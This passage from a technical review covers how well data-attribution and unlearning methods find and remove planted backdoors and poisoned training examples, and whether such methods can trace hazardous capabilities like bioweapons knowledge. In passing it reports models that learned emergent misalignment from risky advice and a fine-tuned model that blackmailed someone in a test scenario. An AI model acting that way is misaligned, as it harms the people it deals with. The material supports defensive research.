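Li and colleagues, who developed Delta-Influence, found a case in which the count was a poor guide. It was their clean-label attack on a single test image, for which Delta-Influence found only a minority of the planted images in CIFAR-10. The researchers retrained without the images it found, then separately without the planted images it had missed:

| Dataset | Planted images removed | Attack success after retraining | Accuracy on clean images |
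|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The 97 that the method found | 0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | The other 403 | 100% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | The 78 that the method found | 0% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | The other 47 | 100% | 72.8% |

No single value of m fits the CIFAR-10 results, because the attack worked in one case with 97 planted images remaining but failed in another with 403. If the planted images were interchangeable, a recall of 19% would have been far too low to stop the attack, but it was enough because the method found the images the attack depended on.

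The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because at the method's 3.3% precision, the first row also involved deleting about 2,800 clean images, while the second involved none. Some of those clean images may have contributed to the misclassification. Removing only the 97 planted images would show whether they alone were responsible.

By contrast, Li and colleagues report that when the trigger was a faint pattern covering the whole image, nearly all the planted images had to be removed before the behaviour went away. Developers can't know in advance whether removing only some of the planted images will be enough, so they have to retrain the model and check.

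### When the full list isn't enough

Retraining removes all influence of the deleted examples, but it often takes too much computation. Approximate unlearning is meant to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods with the complete list of planted examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. None removed every kind of poison or matched retraining.

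The researchers tried four kinds of poison, typically in 1.5% of the data. One was a clean-label attack on particular images, and another was a trigger word in film reviews used to fine-tune GPT-2. A third lowered an image classifier's overall accuracy. The fourth was random noise that didn't noticeably change the model's behaviour but left a measurable trace in its parameters.

Continued training on the clean data repaired most of the general damage. In one test, 750 planted images had lowered accuracy to 81.7%, and ten more passes over the clean data raised it to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But continued training typically failed against the clean-label attack. Gradient ascent, which reverses training steps on the planted examples, helped against the clean-label attack on the image classifier but not against the trigger word in GPT-2. In the test of general damage, it reduced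 the classifier to random guessing.

A common check for unlearning, whether the model still has a suspiciously low loss on the deleted examples, would have missed some of these failures. Most of the methods passed it, but the noise test showed that traces of the examples remained.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why unlearning fails. Planted examples move the parameters further than the same number of random clean examples, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. Planted examples may also move the parameters in a direction that clean examples hardly affect. If the planted shift is (0, 1) and every clean gradient lies along (1, 0), training on clean data cannot reverse it. The evidence for both explanations comes from much simpler linear and logistic regressions, so it is only suggestive for full networks.

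Continued training did better in the Delta-Influence experiments, where it removed attacks about as well as full retraining. Those experiments followed Goel and colleagues' training procedure, which on CIFAR-10 allows continued training to run for a quarter of the original number of steps rather than a tenth. The extra steps may explain part of the difference. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that also assumes a complete list of the poisoned data, likewise found that the success of unlearning varied a lot with the type and setting of the attack.

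### What false alarms cost

The threshold rule does not account for precision, but deleting clean examples can harm the model. Retraining without the images that Delta-Influence flagged left attack success below 5% in all six CIFAR tests. The next best methods, EK-FAC and activation clustering, achieved this in three tests each.

The results on Imagenette, the set of larger photographs, show the effect of false alarms more clearly, because EK-FAC and Delta-Influence both found nearly all the planted images. These are the results after retraining, with the number of clean images calculated from each method's precision:

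| Trigger and method | Planted images removed | Clean images removed | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, EK-FAC | 850 of 858 | About 3,000 | 0.3% | 68.7% |
| Patch, Delta-Influence | 858 of 858 | About 900 | 0.8% | 79.7% |
| Faint pattern, EK-FAC | 298 of 300 | About 2,500 | 0% | 72.4% |
| Faint pattern, Delta-Influence | 298 of 300 | About 900 | 0% | 75.4% |

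Both methods stopped both attacks, but EK-FAC produced more false positives, which came with an accuracy loss of 11 percentage points for the patch and three for the faint pattern.

With approximate unlearning, the cost of a false alarm depends on what the method does with the flagged examples:

| Unlearning method | Treatment of flagged examples | Likely effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Starts again without them | The model has one fewer clean example to learn from |
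| Continued training | Trains the existing model further without them | Much the same, but the model has already learned from the example |
| SCRUB | Pushes the model away from its current answers on them | The model moves away from a correct answer |
| SSD | Shrinks the parameters that matter most to them | The model loses parameters it needs for ordinary images |
| Bad teacher | Trains the model to imitate an untrained network on them | The model learns a random answer |

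Li and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to the images that Delta-Influence flagged. Retraining and continued training removed the attacks and kept accuracy high. SCRUB and SSD also removed them but reduced accuracy. The bad teacher method did not remove them.

Less precise lists of flagged images had worse consequences. SCRUB used with the lists from EK-FAC, activation clustering or spectral signatures left a model that performed no better than an untrained network. Attack success was low only because the model no longer worked. Evaluations therefore need to report attack success together with accuracy on clean data.

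### Did attribution fail, or unlearning?

If the behaviour survives an attempt to remove it, the attribution method may have missed too many of the responsible examples, or the unlearning may have failed on the right ones. In a planted test, the researcher has a complete record and can check each step separately:

| Examples removed | Means of removal | What it means if the behaviour remains |
|---|---|---|
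| Every planted example | Retraining | The model can learn the behaviour from the other data |
| Only the flagged examples | Retraining | Attribution missed examples that are enough to cause it |
| Every planted example | Approximate unlearning | The unlearning method failed |

Goel and colleagues' partial removals show what happens when attribution misses too many planted examples, since retraining fully removes the influence of the deleted ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues' results are failures of unlearning, since the methods had the full list of planted examples. If approximate unlearning on an incomplete list leaves the behaviour in place, either problem could be the cause. A developer with no record of which examples were planted can still separate the two by retraining without the flagged examples, if that is practical. If retraining removes the behaviour and approximate unlearning does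 not, the list was good enough.

### Rewriting examples instead of deleting them

Deletion can also be a poor way to use the examples a method finds. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a behaviour that nobody had planted, which was declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used 64,000 fine-tuning examples and four open language models with one to seven billion parameters.

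For each model, the researchers used EK-FAC to select 1,600 examples predicted to encourage the behaviour and 1,600 predicted to discourage it. They then trained new models after deleting one of these groups, doubling its weight, or keeping its questions but replacing the responses with stock refusals or stock statements of willingness to help. As a control, they made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

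Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, often no larger than for random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the number of examples to 800 or 3,200 didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the responses changed the behaviour much more, in both directions, and the effect generally grew with the number of examples. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after the researchers replaced responses with refusals:

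| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | "Encouraging" examples rewritten | "Discouraging" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The models also declined more questions they should have answered. On OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 77% to 68% after the researchers rewrote the "discouraging" examples.

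Luo and colleagues found the same contrast when they studied refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The original model scored 84% on HarmBench, a set of such requests. Deleting either selected group left the score at about 83%. Replacing the responses in the "encouraging" group with offers to comply lowered the score to 42%, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 63%.

These results don't show that the selected examples originally caused the behaviour. Rewriting gives the model 1,600 new responses to learn from, so it resembles planting examples more than removing them. The comparison with random examples does show that the influence scores identified questions where changing the response has an unusually large effect. Many of the selected questions were themselves unanswerable, which probably helped. Deletion may have had a weak effect because the scores were inaccurate, or because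 the model could learn the same behaviour from the other 97.5% of the data.

Missing some of a backdoor's planted examples might matter less if the ones found are rewritten instead of deleted. Suppose a method finds 400 of 500 planted examples. Deleting them leaves 100 examples that teach the planted response and nothing that contradicts them. Giving the 400 a normal response would add 400 examples that teach the model to ignore the trigger. Replacing planted responses with their clean versions worked better than deletion in the GhostBusters experiments, but those had no trigger, and Luo and colleagues did not test a backdoor. A direct test would repeat Goel and colleagues' partial removals, correcting the labels of the identified images instead of deleting them, and measure whether the backdoor disappears at a lower recall.

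## What do the results imply for hazardous capabilities nobody planted?

A hazardous capability is an ability that could help someone cause serious harm and that a model acquired from ordinary training data. One example is the ability to answer questions about making biological weapons. A developer who wanted to remove it might try to find every document behind it. Planted backdoors are a rough stand-in for that search:

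| | Planted backdoor | Hazardous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | Known, usually from 50 to a few thousand | Unknown and possibly very large |
| Redundancy | Many versions of one lesson | Many documents that teach overlapping parts of a subject |
| Distinctiveness | Usually a shared trigger or an altered response | Some sources are openly on topic, while others look like ordinary science |
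| Query | One triggered input captures the behaviour | Many questions, which draw on different knowledge |
| Complete answer | The experimenter's record | None, because documents contribute to different degrees |

Better attribution can't fix the problem in the last row, because even with exact influence scores, someone has to decide how much a document must contribute to count as a source. For example, a general chemistry textbook might make a model slightly better at thousands of tasks, a few of them dangerous.

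Choosing the query is also harder. A developer would probably average the scores over a set of test questions. If a document helps with only five of 1,000 questions, averaging divides its effect by 200, and it could rank below a textbook that helps a little with all of them.

### Are planted backdoors the easy case?

Most of these differences make planted examples easier to find. One might therefore argue that a method that fails on planted backdoors will also fail on hazardous capabilities, while one that succeeds on backdoors may still fail on capabilities.

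There is good evidence that success doesn't carry over. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee tried the same kinds of method on planted and natural behaviours. For the planted case, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove, so a random choice would find half of the risky ones:

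| Method | Risky examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activation changes | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

To study habits nobody had planted, they fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and examined seven habits it showed afterwards, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each attribution method ranked highest and retrained. For six of the habits, no method reliably did better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the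 model use the phrase less. The exception was that the model refused potentially harmful requests less often after targeted removal.

The methods may have failed because the data they searched did not contain the main sources of the habits. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, every habit except refusal still appeared. They suspect that earlier training had already taught most of the habits and that fine-tuning only brought them out. A hazardous capability may be different, since it depends on specialised knowledge that coding problems are unlikely to supply.

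There is less reason to expect that a method that fails on planted backdoors will also fail on unplanted capabilities, because that depends on why it failed. A text classifier can't find a backdoor whose examples look harmless, but it may easily recognise a document about weapons. Gradient-based methods can miss planted examples because the model has learned them so well that its error on them is close to zero. Large models often see a pretraining document only once or a few times, so their errors on it may stay larger. The number of documents that contain the same information can also differ. In Yu and colleagues' test, TRAK did well when one document stated a fact but badly when 50 did. A dangerous detail that appears in only one document would be closer to the first case.

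### Grammar and facts learned in pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution on grammatical constructions and facts that models learn naturally in pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular construction or fact. When only the model trained with those sentences got a query right, the sentences counted as the correct attribution for that query.

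For each query, they ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the correct sentence than an incorrect twin. These are the best results from three influence estimators on the largest models:

| Property | Example | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
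| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest. Keyword search was perfect on reflexive pronouns, which a short list of words such as "himself" identifies, but did worse than the best estimator on most other properties.

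Even 86% precision at 10 could mean tiny recall, since thousands of sentences may contain the construction. The rankings also relied on an incorrect twin for each sentence. Ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative.

Some of the apparent mistakes were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai et al., 2026) supports this with retraining tests, in which the influential sentences that its filters had missed mattered more than random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. A hazardous capability could well have indirect sources too, and a search for its topic would miss them.

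The results for facts are harder to interpret. On Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten named both parts of the fact, such as the city and the country, while 66% named just one. Sentences that name one part are much more common in the data and might teach a model which answers are likely. But 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these on dividing each gradient by its length, which gives more weight to a name in a very short text.

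Like the model trained on openly licensed text, the Wikipedia model could still produce most of its facts without the obvious sources. It got about 660 of 3,221 facts right, and lost only 261 of these when the researchers withheld the sentences that linked the two names. However, the filters missed some ways of writing the names, and a model can get some answers right by guessing a common one.

The models are small, and each result comes from a single training run. Sindlinger and colleagues also chose grammatical properties that seemed likely to depend on specific examples. A broad capability probably depends on a wider range of documents, which would make its sources harder to identify.

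### Does any single document matter?

The more training documents contain the same information, the less any one of them affects what a model learns. Dai and Gifford (2026) at MIT studied this with image generators in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. They generated an image, then generated another from the same random noise as if one item had been missing from the training data. They repeated this for every item and recorded the largest change in the image. If even the largest change is tiny, no single item is responsible for the image.

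Retraining a model without each item in turn would have taken too much computation. The researchers instead trained several models on different parts of the data and averaged their outputs. To leave out one item, they dropped every model that had seen it. With ten models and each item in exactly five of them, up to 252 items can each have a different set of five models. If one item's five models are dropped, then for any other item, at least one of the remaining models saw it.

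Dai and Gifford built 24 of these ensembles, using between 256 and 162,770 training images. The largest change shrank as the training data grew, a pattern they call attribution decay. The same happened when the missing item was every picture of one person or every work by one artist. In a test on images of digits with only black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever item was missing.

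Dai and Gifford found the same decay when they trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch on 256 or 1,024 images of digits, leaving out one image each time, so it was not just a side effect of dropping models. The decay also persisted when they always removed 1/96 of the data, so it can't be entirely due to each item making up a smaller share of a larger dataset.

Dai and Gifford found that attributing generated images by similarity produced more errors as the datasets grew. They attributed each generated image to the most similar training image, then generated it again with that training image left out. If the new output still most resembled the missing image, the attribution must have been wrong. One generated landscape most resembled a painting by Thomas Jones but hardly changed when they left out all of Jones's work. This is a reason to doubt that representation similarity, which succeeded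 on planted triggers, will work as well on subjects that many documents cover.

Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy in the data causes attribution decay, which would mean that language models show it too. They did not test this. Their results also concern one image, person or artist at a time, so they don't rule out attribution to larger groups. They mention that image generators nearly copy a training image at a rate of about one in a million. By analogy, a rare dangerous detail might have a traceable source even if general knowledge of the same field does not.

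### Traits that survived filtering

Engels and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, found that a model can inherit a trait through fine-tuning even when developers drop the prompts most closely connected to it. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, using either responses from a larger Gemini model or OLMo's original responses, which came from other companies' models.

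Two traits clearly passed only to the model trained on Gemini's responses: refusing to believe that the year was 2026, measured with 800 documents dated 2026, and blackmailing someone in an artificial test scenario. A third trait, expressing distress after users repeatedly said the model's answers were wrong, depended much less on the source of the responses.

They then looked for the responsible prompts. For doubts about the date, they chose the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 where a response involved role-play. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's responses with OLMo's removed the trait. In the opposite test, using Gemini's responses for only these prompts produced it.

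The prompts were therefore enough to cause the trait, but removing them didn't prevent it. According to Engels and Nanda, related behaviour in the remaining responses makes up for what was removed. They are unsure whether the model generalises from milder signs of the trait in those responses or infers from them a whole character that includes the trait. They point out that attribution works well for behaviours that depend on a few examples, but badly when any large enough part of the data can produce the behaviour. Even Gemini's responses to 89 prompts about potentially harmful requests, less than 1% of the data, raised the blackmail rate.

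These results are preliminary and concern a model's tendencies rather than its knowledge. A model can pick up a general tendency to role-play from many kinds of conversation, but it can't learn an obscure laboratory technique from them. Filtering may therefore work better on hazardous knowledge than on tendencies.

### Documents that are openly about the subject

The sources of a hazardous capability may be easier to find than those of a backdoor in one respect, because nobody has disguised them. A document that explains how a pathogen spreads normally uses the vocabulary of the field, and a classifier can recognise it without a query, a trained model or any gradients.

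Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested this approach in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed it, and pretrained models from scratch on the remaining data. This reduced the models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, while preserving useful abilities. For example, if guessing gives 25% and a model trained on unfiltered data scored 55%, the filtered model would score about 45%.

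Two thirds of the measured capability remained. The classifier may have missed some of the harmful documents, or the model may have learned enough from ordinary science to answer many of the questions. The overall result is consistent with either explanation. A better classifier would catch more of the missed documents, but it would do little about knowledge the model had pieced together from textbooks.

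Stricter filtering can work better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a way to filter out biology text that could also help someone cause harm. The pipeline covered more than 400 million documents, according to EleutherAI, the research group behind the project. A list of about 6,000 specialised terms flagged suspicious documents, which a classifier then examined. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. Models trained on the filtered data did badly on questions about the hazardous material and resisted 10,000 steps of further training on it.

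Filtering may also work better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, and the effect was weaker in smaller models.

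These results weaken the argument that natural capabilities must be harder to trace than backdoors. But a topic filter doesn't identify which documents are responsible for a capability. It removes everything on the subject, including many documents that may have had no effect, and leaves any indirect sources in the training data. That is good enough for a developer who only wants a less dangerous model and can do without the harmless documents.

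### Are groups of documents easier to trace?

Attribution might work better at identifying groups of documents than individual ones. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a pretraining corpus support social reasoning and which support science. They averaged scores within categories because they judged the scores for individual documents too noisy to show this.

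One study sorted documents from OLMo 3's training data into 24 topics and 24 formats, for 576 combinations, such as literature in the form of customer support. It took up to 10,000 documents from each combination, about 5.7 million in total, and used TrackStar to score them against four sets of test questions. Averaging the scores within a category reduces random errors, but it can't remove an error that affects the whole category, such as a preference for short documents.

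Across the 576 categories, scores for social reasoning had a correlation of at most 0.22 with scores for the other three tests, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Literature in the form of customer support had the highest score for social reasoning but negative scores for the other tests. Few people would have thought to search there, so group scores can suggest sources that a topic filter would overlook.

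To check whether the scores reflected real effects, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn the highest-scoring documents within each topic and compared this with unlearning random documents from the same topic. They did this three times for each of the 24 topics. The table gives the median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning the high-scoring documents:

| Test | Extra loss (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
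|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning (SocialIQA) | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science and maths knowledge (MMLU STEM) | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social science knowledge (MMLU Social Sciences) | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Science reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

This is good evidence for social reasoning, although the effect is small. For science reasoning, unlearning the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. The unlearning result held up in two other open models, but the important categories differed, so a map made for one model's corpus can't simply be applied to another's. The researchers state that the method doesn't identify individual documents as causes.

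Group averages can also mislead because they ignore category size. Some categories in the full corpus are more than 100,000 times as large as others, so a category with a low average could still contribute more in total than a small one with a high average. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Groups Don't Move as One* that adding up influence scores can also hide opposite effects. If half of a group's documents score +5 and the other half −5, the total is zero, although removing either half would change the model. They therefore divide a group into clusters and weight each cluster's contribution separately, which predicted the effects of changing the data better than a simple sum did.

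Another option is to test whole groups of training data directly. For image generators, *GUDA* estimates how a model would behave without a group of images, such as those in one artistic style, by briefly training the existing model to forget them. Someone has to define the groups in advance. For a hazardous capability, a developer could use group scores to decide which parts of the corpus to search with a classifier or human readers. The result would still depend on how well the classifier or readers recognised individual documents.

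### Seeding known documents as an audit

Nobody can measure recall directly without a complete list of natural sources. An auditor could estimate it by writing harmless documents containing invented facts from the same field and adding these "seeds" to the corpus before training. After training, the auditor would calculate the share of seeds the attribution method found and assume it found the same share of the natural sources.

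Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, used invented documents in much this way, though not to estimate recall for natural sources. They further trained nine open language models on 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles, then tried to identify the article behind each answer. On average, the best standard text search placed the right article in its top ten for 37.3% of answers, and even a ranker trained for the task did so for only 52.2%.

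Suppose an auditor adds 400 seeds to a corpus of ten million documents. The method flags 6,000 documents, including 300 seeds, so its recall on the seeds is 75%. Experts read the other 5,700 and confirm that 900 are natural sources of the capability. If the method also found 75% of the natural sources, there are 900/0.75 = 1,200 of them, and it missed 300.

The number of seeds limits the precision of this estimate. With 400 seeds, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 71% to 79%, which means between 240 and 370 missed documents. But the calculation assumes that seeds are exactly as easy to find as natural sources, and a mistake here matters much more:

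| True recall for natural sources | Total natural sources | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, the same as for seeds | 1,200 | 300 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 900 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,100 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 8,100 |

The auditor would see the same 300 seeds and 900 confirmed sources in every row.

Seeds are probably easier to find than many natural sources. Each seed states its fact directly, while some natural sources provide only part of the necessary knowledge. The auditor also knows exactly which question to ask about each seed. Seeds may share a writing style, and if the auditor adds them late in training, as with *DataDignity*'s articles, their effect may have faded less. Some methods could instead find natural sources more easily. For example, a classifier trained to recognise dangerous text might ignore harmless seeds and still find most of the natural documents.

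An auditor could reduce the problem by varying the seeds more. Some could state a fact openly, while others give only one step towards it or mention it in passing in a long document. The auditor could spread them throughout training and hide them from the people running the attribution method. Reporting recall separately for each kind of seed would be more useful than a single average. If the method found 95% of the direct statements but only 10% of the partial ones, the developer would know which natural sources it was likely to miss.

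Reading a random sample of the corpus avoids the assumption, but it is impractical when sources are rare. With 1,200 sources among ten million documents, experts would have to read more than 800,000 documents to find about 100. They could instead check a sample of the documents the method didn't flag. If they read 3,000 and found no sources, they could be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the unflagged documents were sources, which could still be 10,000 documents in this corpus. Larger pretraining corpora would also produce far more false alarms for the experts to read.

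Recall measured on seeds can support a limited claim, for example that a method found 75% of a particular kind of document in one model's training data at a stated cut-off. This would be enough to compare methods or to reject one that misses most direct statements. It couldn't show that the developer has found every source, or that deleting the flagged documents would remove the capability, because the missed ones might be enough to teach it.

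To make that stronger claim, a developer would have to retrain the model without the flagged documents and test it. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a lower score on a test of hazardous knowledge is only indirect evidence and doesn't show that the capability is completely or robustly gone. A stricter test would also try to restore the capability by fine-tuning the model, as *Deep Ignorance* did.
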